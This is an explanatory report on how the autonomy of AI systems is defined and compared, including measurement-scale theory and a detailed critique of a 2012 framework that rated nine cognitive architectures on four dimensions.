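# Comparing the autonomy of AI systems: qualitative frameworks, levels and metrics

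## What autonomy means in a machine, and what measuring it would require

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it pursues goals in its environment without outside direction or help. Engineers apply the word to drones, planetary rovers, cars and thermostats, and in the 2020s also to language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that they can act over many steps. People who choose, supervise or regulate such systems will eventually want to compare their autonomy, but there is no accepted unit for measuring it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that AI research has no standard way even to classify degrees of autonomy.

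Researchers have mostly made do with comparison frameworks, which are sets of dimensions, such as learning or independence from humans, with guidance for rating systems on each. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) compared nine cognitive architectures (software designs that join functions such as memory, learning and planning into one general agent), but wrote that their framework was "not intended to provide hard metrics". Whether such metrics are possible depends partly on what autonomy is and partly on what measurement requires.

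### Automation, capability and intelligence

A washing machine finishes its cycle by itself once started, but few people would call it autonomous. Thórisson and Helgasson use this example to show how easily autonomy and automation are confused, and add that a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco might also count as merely automatic. Their working definition requires an autonomous system to handle unforeseen variations in its task and environment by learning, so that it gets better over time at reaching its high-level goals.

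Aerospace engineers make a similar distinction. In *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, Frost, Goebel and Celaya draw on Bruce Clough's work on drones to contrast an autopilot, which executes its plan exactly as programmed, with an autonomous guidance system, which can decide on actions without outside influence. In *Autonomous Systems*, the NASA scientist Fong (2018) illustrates automation with a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track, and autonomy with the Curiosity rover, which drives from point to point on Mars using stereo vision and its own path planning. Automation, then, means carrying out a fixed procedure without human intervention and with no need to adapt to unforeseen events.

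*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, by the control engineer Antsaklis, explains why the unforeseen matters to autonomy. If designers knew everything about a system and its surroundings, they could program every step in advance, and the system would have nothing to decide for itself. A driverless train between airport terminals faces little uncertainty, mostly in how passengers get on and off. A driverless car in a city faces much more, including traffic lights, pedestrians, weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. On this view, automation and autonomy differ by degree, and the train is less autonomous than the car.

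Antsaklis also compares two thermostats with the same goal, comfort at the lowest energy use. Residents have to reset the simple one whenever they go out, come home or go to bed. The smart one has occupancy sensors and a model of what people find comfortable by day and by night, so it reaches the goal with fewer interventions and is more autonomous. Nothing in the example requires the smart thermostat to learn. Thórisson and Helgasson include learning in their definition of autonomy, while Antsaklis deliberately leaves out the means by which a system reaches its goals. Antsaklis's wider definition seems the safer starting point, since it leaves open whether learning makes a system more autonomous, which a definition that includes learning would settle in advance.

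*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE, sorts driving features into six "levels of driving automation", from none to full. The standard rejects the term "autonomous vehicle" because, as the US standards institute ANSI (2018) explains, even a highly self-sufficient car depends on communication and cooperation with outside entities. This reason for doubting that a self-driving car is autonomous differs from the one in the 2012 paper, which was that the car might only be executing a sophisticated routine.

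Capability is what a system can achieve, whether or not anyone allows it to act alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish it from autonomy by noting that an agent that does very well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Conversely, a weak agent can run unsupervised for a long time on a simple, well-defined job, such as working through a stream of calculations in the background. Yet most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks.

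Autonomy and capability are not completely separate. An agent that works through the night unsupervised and finishes nothing has plenty of autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, which is the extent to which an agent is built to operate without its user. Antsaklis requires the capacity to achieve the goal, so by that definition the agent has no autonomy, at least for this goal. If autonomy means pursuing goals and capability means attaining them, the agent is highly autonomous but not very capable, which is also how most people would describe it. The example is a reason to be wary of any rating that mixes the two without making this explicit.

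Intelligence is also distinct from autonomy. Frost and colleagues leave intelligence tests such as the Turing test out of their review of autonomy metrics, arguing that a system's intelligence does not predict whether it will attain its goals. Antsaklis writes that "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it." More sensors or a narrower task can also help a system achieve autonomy.

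### Autonomous from whom, and for what

In each of these examples, the system does without a particular party's help in a particular matter. The cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, made this the core of the concept by treating autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y with respect to Z. Saying only that "X is autonomous" is therefore incomplete, just as saying only that "X is taller" is.

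Y can be the physical environment. A system has autonomy from its environment if it does more than respond to stimuli, so that outside inputs do not fix its behaviour. Y can also be another agent that is able or willing to influence, control or exploit the system. A system can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A thermostat that switches on at a fixed temperature does so without anyone's command at that moment, but the room's temperature wholly determines what it does. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012), a commentary on the 2012 framework, identifies autonomy in delegation as of special interest for artificial agents. In delegation, the system acts on behalf of a user or a boss and still has some independence from that same person. Y does not have to be human. Feng and colleagues count any entity that issues the initial request as a user, so a chatbot that calls on a specialised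 medical agent is that agent's user.

Z can be a skill, perception, planning, a resource such as energy or information, or permission to act. A system may make its own plan but lack permission to carry it out. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) define an agent as dependent when it is not autonomous for a given resource and goal. They add that working in a group limits an agent's autonomy in some respects but can increase it in others, because the group supplies powers that the agent lacked.

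Z can also be the system's own goals. Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns what goals to have. A system with motivational autonomy acts on its own motives, while one with only executive autonomy carries out orders with some freedom over timing and means. Most engineering definitions cover only executive autonomy. For example, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, as Frost and colleagues quote it, defines a drone's autonomy as its ability to achieve a goal that human operators have assigned. The smart thermostat has executive autonomy from the residents over when to heat, but no autonomy over whether to pursue comfort.

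Two people can rank the same pair of machines in opposite orders without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose one drone finds its own route but needs an operator to approve each landing, while another lands by itself but only follows routes that the operator has drawn. The first has more autonomy from the operator in navigation, and the second has more in landing. Antsaklis compares using "autonomous" without qualification to using "optimal" that way, which means little until somebody specifies the quantity to optimise and the constraints.

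### A design, a running system, a permission

X needs the same care as Y and Z, because a rating may attach to any of three objects.

Thórisson and Helgasson rated designs. A reader can judge an architecture's provisions for learning or for managing its resources without watching it run. A running system is a specific build with its own data, tools, hardware and location. What it does without help can fall short of the design or depend on conditions the design doesn't specify. A permission is what somebody allows the system to do alone in one deployment, and it can change overnight without any change to the software.

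Of these objects, permission is the one people most often confuse with the others. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework they built at ExxonMobil to keep it separate. They rate an agent twice, on five levels of what it can technically do and on five levels of what the company authorises it to do. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. Ability limits permission, because it makes no sense to let an agent that can only advise run a workflow. Within that limit, the level of permission depends on risk, accountability and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are easy to reverse, unlike commands to a chemical process. The company rated one of its own data-engineering agents high on ability and deliberately held it to a lower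 level of permission.

Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one research agent that a designer could build with the same model, tools, environment and user request. The versions range from an assistant that waits for the user's lead to an agent that the user only observes, so "the autonomy of the model" has no single value across the five. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied millions of interactions with its agents to find out how much autonomy people grant them. It found that its coding agent was working alone for longer. This finding is about a system in use, so either a better model or more trusting users could explain it.

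Measuring autonomy also requires specifying the boundary of the system, because that boundary determines what counts as outside help. In ANSI's account, the SAE levels apply to individual automation features rather than to the whole vehicle, which may have several such features. Antsaklis notes that a car and its driver together form a system with high autonomy because the driver's corrections come from inside it, while the car's control systems alone have less autonomy.

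### What a scale allows one to say

Even if X, Y and Z are all settled, we still need a way to put a number on the result. The standard vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a psychologist, was responding to a British scientific committee whose 19 members had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and still disagreed about as much as when they started. He suggested that they were arguing about what the word "measurement" meant. If it means assigning numerals to things according to rules, then different rules produce different kinds of scale, and each kind supports different statements.

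| Scale | Everyday example | Renumbering that loses no information | Strongest statement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any exchange of labels | A and B belong to the same class, or to different ones |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Any change that keeps the order | A ranks above B |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | The gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D |
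| Ratio | Length in centimetres | Multiplying by a positive constant | A has twice as much as B |

The third column matters most. A statement is safe only if it stays true under every renumbering that the scale allows. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the example of temperature. A place at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because that ratio depends on where Celsius puts its zero. In Fahrenheit, the same two places are at 68 and 50 degrees.

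Ordinal scales allow even less. On the Mohs scale of hardness, a mineral ranks above another if it can scratch it, and the numbers from 1 to 10 record only that order. A group of minerals rated 2, 3 and 4 has the same average as a group rated 3, 3 and 3. Replacing each rating with 2 raised to that power keeps the minerals in the same order, but the first group becomes 4, 8 and 16, with an average of about 9.3, and the second becomes 8, 8 and 8, with an average of 8. The original averages were equal only because of how the ranks were numbered, and sums or averages of autonomy ratings may depend on the numbering in the same way.

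Stevens also gave a test for telling the scales apart. If the numbers serve their purpose just as well after they are squared, the scale is not even an interval scale. The SAE levels only give an order, because a regulator could replace the numbers 0 to 5 with their squares, 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and use them exactly as before.

Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Norman Campbell and others denied that ordering alone counts as measurement. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that later users of the typology have ignored decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data, though strictly improper, often lead to useful results. The most relevant objection here is Larroulet Philippi's,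 that a researcher may not know that the steps of a scale are equal but may still know that no step is three times as large as another. A flat ban on averages would discard that knowledge, which is more than an order but less than an interval scale. Under this objection, anyone who wants more than an order from a set of autonomy levels need not show that the steps are equal, but still needs some evidence about their size.

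### Ratings, and whether to believe them

This report uses three terms for the results of a comparison. A profile lists a system's rating on each dimension of a framework, without combining them. A level of autonomy is a step on a single ordered scale, assigned to a whole system, function or deployment. A metric, or hard metric, is a number produced by a fixed, repeatable procedure with a defined unit or scale. For example, the number of times per day that residents adjust a thermostat is a metric, unlike a panel's verdict that the thermostat is "highly autonomous".

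A metric can be reliable, meaning that it tends to give the same result again, but have little construct validity, the degree to which a rating or number reflects the property in its name. Hours of unattended running, for example, form a ratio scale, and any two observers with a clock will agree on them. But a refrigerator may run for ten years without anyone touching its controls, so using this metric to measure autonomy would place it far above the Curiosity rover. Reliability between different people who judge the same system is called inter-rater reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, also discusses test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated measurements. Most autonomy frameworks rely on human judgement, so they need inter-rater reliability first.

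Validity takes more evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. Its questions include whether an evaluation covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether it agrees with related measures while staying distinct from unrelated ones. A rating of autonomy that rose and fell exactly with capability benchmark scores would be suspect on the last point. Validity also applies to a particular use of the scores, not to the test itself, a principle that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from educational testing. The same rating might help an engineer choose between two rovers but be useless to a court apportioning blame.

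It helps to know at which stage a dispute arises, because testing can resolve only some disputes. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adopts a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier with four stages: the loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instrument (such as a questionnaire or a scoring rule), and the resulting measurements. Test driving is the right way to resolve a dispute over whether a particular car needed its driver's help on a particular road, since that dispute concerns the instrument or its readings. It can't resolve whether a self-driving car that never learns can be autonomous, which is a dispute about the definition.

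"A is more autonomous than B" is sometimes plainly an ordinal claim. If two systems have the same goals and A can reach them under every uncertainty that B can handle and more, Antsaklis would rank A higher, and the ranking needs no unit. He finds the comparison much harder when the goals differ. Thórisson and Helgasson would call one system more autonomous if it performs more tasks of higher complexity, operates in more complex environments and is better able to improve and adapt. These criteria don't settle how to rank two systems when each leads in a different respect, which an ordinal scale would have to do. Saying that the gap between A and B has narrowed would require an interval scale, and saying that A is twice as autonomous as B would require a ratio scale. Which of these scales, if any, is justified for comparing autonomy?

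## The 2012 framework: four dimensions and nine architectures

Thórisson and Helgasson wrote that concrete sets of tasks and environments for comparing levels of autonomy would be highly desirable, but that the state of the field in 2012 ruled them out. Researchers had demonstrated each cognitive architecture on its own tasks, and these hardly overlapped, so it is hard to see what single score could have compared them. Agents built on the Ymir architecture held face-to-face conversations with people. Psychologists used another architecture, ACT-R, to predict human performance on various tasks. AKIRA had controlled a simulated praying mantis, and the predecessor of LIDA negotiated job assignments for US Navy personnel.

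The 2012 paper identified no common test mature enough to fill the gap, and mentioned one recent proposal, the Toy Box Problem, only as a possibility. It described Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), an existing framework for rating unmanned vehicles, as having limited use for cognitive architectures, partly because the ALFUS developers had left learning for future work.

The 2012 framework's own working definition requires an autonomous system to cope with the unforeseen by learning. Learning here means that when the system meets a situation somewhat like an earlier one, it consistently changes its response according to what worked before. The intended scale runs from purely reactive systems such as thermostats, which have zero autonomy, to independent thinkers such as primates.

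This is not a formal definition, and it doesn't tell a rater what to look for in a piece of software. In their reply to nine commentaries on the paper, Thórisson and Helgasson explained that they had not aimed to define autonomy, but had described an imaginary system that most people would agree is autonomous and asked how well each architecture would support it. They added that one kind they considered was autonomy from the designer or operator.

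### The exploration robot

The imaginary system is an exploration robot. Its creators may send it to Mars, the Sahara, the Amazon jungle or the deep ocean, but neither they nor the robot know beforehand which. Its body can withstand the physical conditions in all of these places. It has some general knowledge and some high-level exploration goals, but it knows nothing about the specific mission, and the environment may change after it arrives. Missions have a time limit but are otherwise open-ended. Exploring a place means learning about it by observing and acting, so the robot has to learn while trying to survive.

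Thórisson and Helgasson then work out what the robot's mind would need. The jungle supplies far more sensory data than the robot can process in full, so it needs attention, a way to select which data to process and how deeply. To direct its attention well, it has to predict what will happen next. It can't rely on trial and error where mistakes are irreversible, and it can't observe every cause directly, so it has to reason and use models of its surroundings to fill the gaps. It should also be able to examine and improve its own workings, possibly including how it learns.

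The paper draws four themes from this story: real-time operation, resource management, learning, and meta-learning (learning to learn). A threat in the jungle sets a deadline for acting. The robot's energy, processing capacity and time are limited. It has to find out quickly which of its actuators work best where it has landed, and it can also improve its own methods of learning.

But attention, prediction and reasoning are just as prominent in the example as these four dimensions, and the authors say that they assume memory, perception, reasoning and planning are also necessary. They chose the four because they believed they were good indicators of a system's level of autonomy. They don't test that belief, and several commentators would have chosen differently.

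One of the commentators, Frank van der Velde, also thought the example was too demanding. He pointed out that no human would go to Mars without special preparation and that a city dweller would hardly survive alone in the Amazon. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that the robot is hypothetical and meant to bring out cognitive abilities, and that its sturdy body gives it more opportunity than a human to learn on the job. This seems fair if the robot only marks the top of a scale. But then nobody has seen a system at the top, so a rater has to imagine what would deserve full marks.

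### The four dimensions

Thórisson and Helgasson use "real-time operation" to mean how a system performs relative to the passage of time and the speed of events in its environment, not how fast its processors are. One factor is granularity, the amount of processing the system does without interruption before it accepts new information. A robot that deliberates for ten seconds at a stretch will not respond in time to a snake that strikes within one second, however good its conclusions are. A closely related factor is reactiveness, which covers how readily new events can interrupt the system and how efficiently it gets from sensing to acting. The planning horizon is how far into the future the system can carry out tasks and form expectations. Uptime is whether it can run constantly or needs periods off-line.

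Resource management concerns what a system does when data arrive faster than it can process them, which in a complex environment may be most of the time. The system mainly has to prioritise, by deciding which information matters to its current goals and which goals should be active at all. The authors ask which resources the system manages (usually computation and memory, sometimes time) and how its performance changes as the number of active goals grows.

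Learning, the general ability to improve performance over time, has the longest list of factors. The framework includes a system's learning styles, which are the ways it can learn and the methods it uses. A system may learn only from the results of its own recent actions, or also by observing its surroundings, imitating others or following instructions. It may use one method or several, such as logical inference or reinforcement learning, in which actions that bring rewards become more likely. The framework also covers how a system integrates new knowledge with old, since new knowledge can conflict with what it already knows or damage existing skills. The learning rate is how much exposure to the environment a system needs to acquire a skill, and how reliable the skill then is. Capacity determines how long the system keeps knowledge, and in what form. What it does when that capacity runs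 out is partly a matter of resource management, another of the four dimensions.

Meta-learning covers changes a system makes to how it learns and how it controls its inner workings, where these improve its performance. The factors are how the system introspects, how it evaluates itself, and what kinds of change it can make to its own operation. A chess program that adjusts its assessment of positions after each game is learning. If it detected that it learned more from losses than from wins and rewrote its training routine accordingly, that would be meta-learning. The authors accept that a system could be autonomous without meta-learning, but they made it a separate dimension because they expected it to make much higher levels of autonomy possible and because few architectures had any.

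None of these factors has a unit, a threshold or a weight, although some could have been measured. An engineer could time a system's longest uninterruptible computation in milliseconds, or count the trials it needs to learn a task. The authors instead used the factors to guide their judgment of each design, which they based mostly on published descriptions and, in a few cases, also on correspondence with the designer.

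### The nine architectures

There are probably about three hundred cognitive architectures. Thórisson and Helgasson chose nine that existed as running systems, to show a range of approaches and partly to draw attention to issues they thought AI research had ignored. ACT-R is a model of human cognition. NARS is designed to reason when both knowledge and computing resources are insufficient. OSCAR also reasons under uncertainty, and can withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. In AKIRA, many small modules strengthen or weaken their links to one another depending on how well they succeed. CLARION builds explicit rules on top of what neural networks have learned. LIDA implements a theory of consciousness in which groups of data compete to be broadcast to the whole system.

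The remaining three are Ymir, Soar and Ikon Flux, which the authors themselves picked out to illustrate the range.

Thórisson developed Ymir in the 1990s for agents that converse with people face to face. Its layers work at different speeds, so a fast layer produces quick reactions while a slower one works out what to say. Every piece of data has a time stamp. The higher layers can switch modules in the lower ones on and off, a crude form of attention. However, programmers specify all the modules and their possible connections in advance, and Ymir does not change them while it runs. Its only learning came from reinforcement-learning modules that researchers added later.

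By 2012, Soar had been in development for about 30 years. It works in a repeating decision cycle, in which it searches its memory for knowledge relevant to its goal. If it doesn't find enough, it sets itself a smaller goal, and if necessary a smaller one still. It can compress a solution into a rule that it applies directly the next time. The 2012 paper mainly criticizes how Soar handles time. The steps of the cycle follow a rigid sequence, a cycle can take much longer when Soar gets stuck, and the design assumes that Soar can always process all incoming data. The paper concludes that Soar is incapable of real-time operation in principle, and that extra processors would not help much. Soar can reason about its own operation, but its learning mechanisms stay fixed.

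Ikon Flux starts from a small hand-built specification and is designed to grow from there by itself. It constantly observes its environment and its own operation, and builds models from what it observes. Forward models predict what will follow from the present state, and inverse models determine how to reach a desired state. It can run simulations with these models before it acts. It allocates its limited computing resources to data and processes according to their current importance. It also applies the same learning mechanism to its own workings, so it can reconfigure its own structure, which none of the other eight architectures can do. It needs considerably more computing power than they do.

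### From verdicts to plus marks

Thórisson and Helgasson wrote a short review of each architecture, then condensed it into a small table with one entry per dimension. Most entries have a verdict, such as "yes", "some" or "no", and a sentence or two of explanation. LIDA, for example, gets "some" for resource management because it filters data through a form of attention that it can learn to improve, but processes the data in the same way however much computing power is available.

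*Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: A Comparative Review* then compares the architectures on each dimension in turn, giving most of the reasoning behind their order. On real-time operation, NARS ranks below Ymir and Ikon Flux because it represents time only relatively, as one event coming before or after another, which is less useful for meeting precise deadlines. OSCAR's reasoning can be interrupted at any time and still give its best answer so far, but the architecture as a whole can't. On resource management, Ikon Flux sets its own priorities, while NARS relies on the user for the initial priorities of tasks. AKIRA gives priority to relevant modules but doesn't filter the data from its sensors. On learning, NARS and OSCAR use logic, which the paper describes as a poor fit for physical skills. AKIRA learns by adjusting the links between modules, which suits skills but leaves little or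 no room for symbolic reasoning.

The 2012 framework gives each architecture zero to five plus marks on each of the four dimensions and adds them up, so the highest possible total is 20.

| Architecture | Real-time operation | Resource management | Learning | Meta-learning | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| CLARION | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
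| LIDA | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| NARS | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| OSCAR | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 9 |
| Ymir | Yes | Yes | Only in added modules | Not supported | 8 |
| Soar | Not addressed | No | Yes | No | 7 |
| AKIRA | No | Yes | Partial | No | 7 |
| ACT-R | Not addressed | Not supported | Yes | Not supported | 6 |

An architecture gets no marks for a dimension it severely fails to address. To get five, it must have significant potential to address the dimension in the robot's situation and strong demonstrated results. The authors placed all other scores relative to these two extremes, an approximate procedure they describe as their "best effort".

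A reader could not work out the marks from the verdicts. Soar got none for real-time operation or resource management, so all seven of its marks are for learning and meta-learning. It could get at most five for learning, so at least two are for meta-learning, where its verdict is "no". OSCAR got two for meta-learning with a verdict of "partial". The verdicts for NARS are at least as good as those for CLARION in every column, and better for real-time operation, yet the totals are equal. The dimension-by-dimension comparison partly explains this. It places CLARION above NARS, Soar and OSCAR on meta-learning because CLARION has a dedicated module that monitors its operation and adjusts its other modules. So the marks reflect distinctions that are missing from the one-word verdicts, but another team with the same reviews would still not know how many marks to give.

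The score for Ikon Flux needs particular caution. Even full marks for real-time operation and resource management would bring it only to 10, so at least seven of its 17 marks must be for learning and meta-learning, the two dimensions on which the authors note a lack of demonstrations. They say in a footnote that the score is only indicative. They also had ties to Ikon Flux. Its developer, Eric Nivel, had described it in a technical report from their school at Reykjavik University, and it was a main influence on a new architecture in the EU project that helped fund their paper. Favouritism may explain the high score, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Thórisson's own Ymir came sixth, and a design centred on self-directed growth would be expected to do well when one of the four dimensions covers such growth.

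Thórisson and Helgasson did not intend the framework as a source of hard metrics, yet they add up each architecture's marks and call the sum its final score. They order the table by this score and write that Ikon Flux reaches relatively high on their autonomy scale. In their reply to the commentators, they described the comparison more modestly as a first approximation. Adding the marks gives meta-learning the same weight as real-time operation, but in the 2012 paper they call meta-learning less critical than fundamental support for real-time operation. The marks are also at best ordinal, so it is doubtful whether such totals mean anything.

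The scores rate autonomy only indirectly. In the caption to their table, Thórisson and Helgasson describe autonomy as the ability to act independently in the real world, and the dimensions as key features underlying it. A high total therefore means that a design has much of what they think autonomy requires, whether or not anyone has watched the system act independently.

### Neglected time and hand-built designs

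The authors' main conclusion from the ratings is that designers of cognitive architectures tend to ignore real-time operation and resource management. They argue that nothing in the real world has unlimited time or computing power, so an architecture that assumes either can only support toy problems. They ask why Soar, after 30 years, did not have more powerful capabilities and more practical applications. For most complex systems, they consider adding the missing functions later intractable, since making a largely timeless architecture sensitive to time would affect nearly every part of it. They note that the architectures with the highest totals had a more complete set of functions from the start.

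The ratings only partly support this conclusion. Three of the nine architectures are rated "no" or the equivalent for real-time operation and three for resource management, but seven are for meta-learning, so designers neglected that dimension most. Real-time operation and resource management look neglected mainly in comparison with learning, which every architecture had in some form. And since the authors chose the nine partly to highlight neglected issues, the sample can't show how common the neglect is. The argument that a system must handle limited time and resources to work in the real world is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the ratings.

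Helgason (2013), the paper's second author, returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He writes that most AI architectures are built on the false assumption that computing resources are infinite or sufficient, and he proposes an attention mechanism as a remedy. The thesis draws on the 2012 paper and covers the same nine architectures plus three others, so it develops the diagnosis but does not confirm it independently.

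Thórisson and Helgasson's other conclusion is that "constructionist" AI cannot produce anything near human-level intelligence. They use the term for systems whose parts programmers design by hand, with learning confined to the content or to particular modules. As such systems grow, the interactions between parts multiply until designers can no longer manage them. They recommend "constructivist" AI, in which a system organises its own growth based on experience. Ikon Flux is their best example of this approach, and they rank CLARION a close second overall. They thought the first hints of machines with human-level intelligence might appear around 2030 or shortly afterwards, but only if researchers found methods that did not rely on hand-building.

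Developers of large language models have since obtained broad abilities by training neural networks instead of programming each cognitive function, which fits the authors' doubts about hand-building. But people still design these networks, and a network's structure normally stays fixed while it runs, so these are not the self-reconfiguring systems the authors thought most promising.

Ikon Flux led to AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. In their reply, Thórisson and Helgasson announced forthcoming results in which an AERA agent changed its own operation and structure as it ran. They responded to the concern that such changes could wreck a system by saying the agent could simulate and evaluate them first. A later thesis, *Autonomous causal generalization*, added a mechanism for learning by analogy to AERA and tested it on several robot tasks. This is evidence that researchers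 could build on the approach, but because it concerns a successor, it does not show that Ikon Flux deserved its 17 marks in 2012.

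## Are these four the right dimensions of autonomy?

The journal that published the 2012 paper printed nine short commentaries alongside it, and Thórisson and Helgasson replied to each. They write in the reply that no commentator challenged their core points or main conclusions. This is fair for their complaint about the neglect of time and resources, which several commentators endorsed, but less fair for the four dimensions. Some commentators thought autonomy requires things that the framework leaves out, one described an autonomous system that doesn't need to operate in real time, and Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, argued that the line between learning and meta-learning is too unclear to support a rating.

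### Whose goals?

Castelfranchi thought the four dimensions lacked one for goal autonomy, that is, whether a system has motives of its own. He also thought the emphasis on resource management was slightly misplaced, because resources are only means. When two tasks compete for a processor, the real choice is between the goals they serve.

The reply calls such distinctions "a bit over the top" for the relatively primitive architectures of the time. It suggests that one kind of autonomy the framework covers, independence from the designer or operator, might correspond to goal autonomy. But the exploration robot gets its high-level goals from its creators, and none of the dimensions covers where a system's goals come from. Resource management covers only how a system chooses among the goals it has. The dimensions therefore leave out something Thórisson and Helgasson themselves require for full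 autonomy, since they write in answer to another commentator that a fully autonomous system should make its own goals and decide case by case whether to accept anyone else's.

A later comparison gives some idea of how much this omission mattered. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2023), in *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures*, rate motivation from 0 to 3. At level 0 a robot pursues one goal set by its designer, and at level 1 it chooses among several such goals. At level 2 it also generates sub-goals, and at level 3 it discovers goals that nobody specified at design time. They put ACT-R at 0, CLARION and LIDA at 1, and Soar at 2. Soar therefore ranks above CLARION and LIDA on motivation, although in the 2012 comparison it had 7 marks in total and they had 15 each.

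However, a sub-goal still serves a goal that someone else set. Only level 3 captures what Castelfranchi meant, and none of these four architectures reaches it, so a strict goal dimension would not have separated them. It would matter in a comparison that included systems with goals of their own. It would be better to keep the goal rating separate there, since a buyer who wants a machine to carry out assigned work may see a high rating as a defect.

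### Bodies and clocks

Antonio Chella thinks a seriously autonomous agent needs a body and has to use it in long, close interaction with its surroundings. One of his examples is Ecobot, a robot that looks for insects and converts them into energy to run on. Another is a starfish-like robot that moves at random to build a model of its own body, then revises the model if the body is damaged. He wrote that the architectures in the 2012 paper, by contrast, stay more or less the same whatever they encounter.

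Thórisson and Helgasson answered that embodiment interested them least, and that they saw no reason to think intelligence needs a particular kind of body. But Vernon, Metta and Sandini had already included embodiment and motivation among the characteristics they used to compare cognitive architectures.

Chella's own examples make it doubtful that embodiment should be a separate dimension. He concedes that insects would score very well on embodiment but are poor candidates for autonomy, and that every program runs on some physical device. Ecobot is independent in one respect, its energy supply. The story of the exploration robot lists energy among the limited resources, but the paper's account of resource management mentions only computation, memory and time. Adding energy to that list would answer much of the objection without a fifth dimension.

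Włodzisław Duch raised the opposite problem, that some autonomous systems don't need one of the dimensions, real-time operation. His example was a program that explores scientific journal sites, collects results and uses them to build models of organisms. It pursues a goal, plans, and relates new results to information it already has, all without supervision. It doesn't have to operate in real time because the journals stay the same while it works. In the 2012 table, such a program could lose up to five marks out of 20 for lacking this unneeded ability.

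The reply doesn't mention this program. It addresses only Duch's complaint that the framework ignores creativity, which the authors regard as a sign of powerful learning rather than a separate function. The original paper partly answers the objection, because Thórisson and Helgasson call real-time operation central for systems in environments that "march to their own clock". The dimension therefore applies to a robot in the jungle but hardly at all to a program in a library. A total that counts real-time operation for every system measures suitability for the robot's mission more than autonomy in general.

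### Growing up and getting help

The robot is supposed to cope in the Amazon with no special preparation, but Frank van der Velde pointed out that a human needs about 20 years of development before beginning to explore such places. He considers development to be more than learning, because it changes the structure that does the learning. A child's brain has to reach a certain complexity before the child can learn a language, and learning the language then shapes the brain. Someone who has not learned a language by about age 12 will never fully learn one. He also noted that real-time operation, resource management and meta-learning are quite limited in humans just when their development is at its peak. A small child would therefore rate poorly on three of the four dimensions.

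Thórisson and Helgasson replied that they use "learning" more broadly than he does. They would probably classify development as structural learning, meaning experience-based changes to the cognitive system's structure. This brings development into the framework, but it doesn't fit their own ratings of the nine architectures, where they treat structural change as a matter of meta-learning. Soar and NARS rate low on meta-learning partly because they change only their content, while Ikon Flux rates high because it can also change its structure.

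Nikolaos Mavridis questioned whether an autonomous system should have to manage alone. Much of what people achieve depends on other people, including past generations who wrote things down. A machine could likewise borrow sensors and processing power over the internet. If it had no camera, it could ask a person to look, and treat that person's eyes as temporarily part of its body. Instead of operation in isolation, he would require sustainable cooperation with whatever other intelligent entities are available.

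The authors agreed that this was worth pursuing but said it extends their framework without making any dimension redundant. They see no fundamental difference between searching the internet and a robot turning its head. They require self-sufficiency only in the sense that a fully autonomous system makes its own goals.

That answer deals with direction from outside but not with help. A system may well accept a lot of help and still decide for itself what to do. But if asking a person to look is like turning one's head, it is hard to see why asking a person what to do next is any different. A robot that phoned its operator before each step could then count as self-sufficient, if the operator were counted as part of the robot. Evaluators therefore have to decide which helpers belong to a system before they can rate its independence.

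### What counts as meta-learning?

Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin, who worked on LIDA, complained that the paper uses meta-learning to compare architectures without defining the term. It can mean monitoring and regulating one's own learning, which they agreed is critical in humans, but machine-learning researchers use it differently. They asked whether it also includes an agent making major changes to its own architecture, and saw no justification for thinking such changes necessary or even valuable. They suggested that the best approach to meta-learning for the foreseeable future might be for humans to keep designing and testing architectures.

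In reply, Thórisson and Helgasson said that a formal definition of meta-learning could fill several papers and would not obviously be useful. They thought it specific enough to describe meta-learning as the general process of improving one's own learning performance and capabilities. They added that humans are limited in this dimension because the brain's fixed structures and operating principles rule out deliberate redesign. But their scale of autonomy places independent thinkers such as primates at its upper end. If humans can be at that end without redesigning their own brains, it is unclear why an architecture should need to redesign itself to get the highest score.

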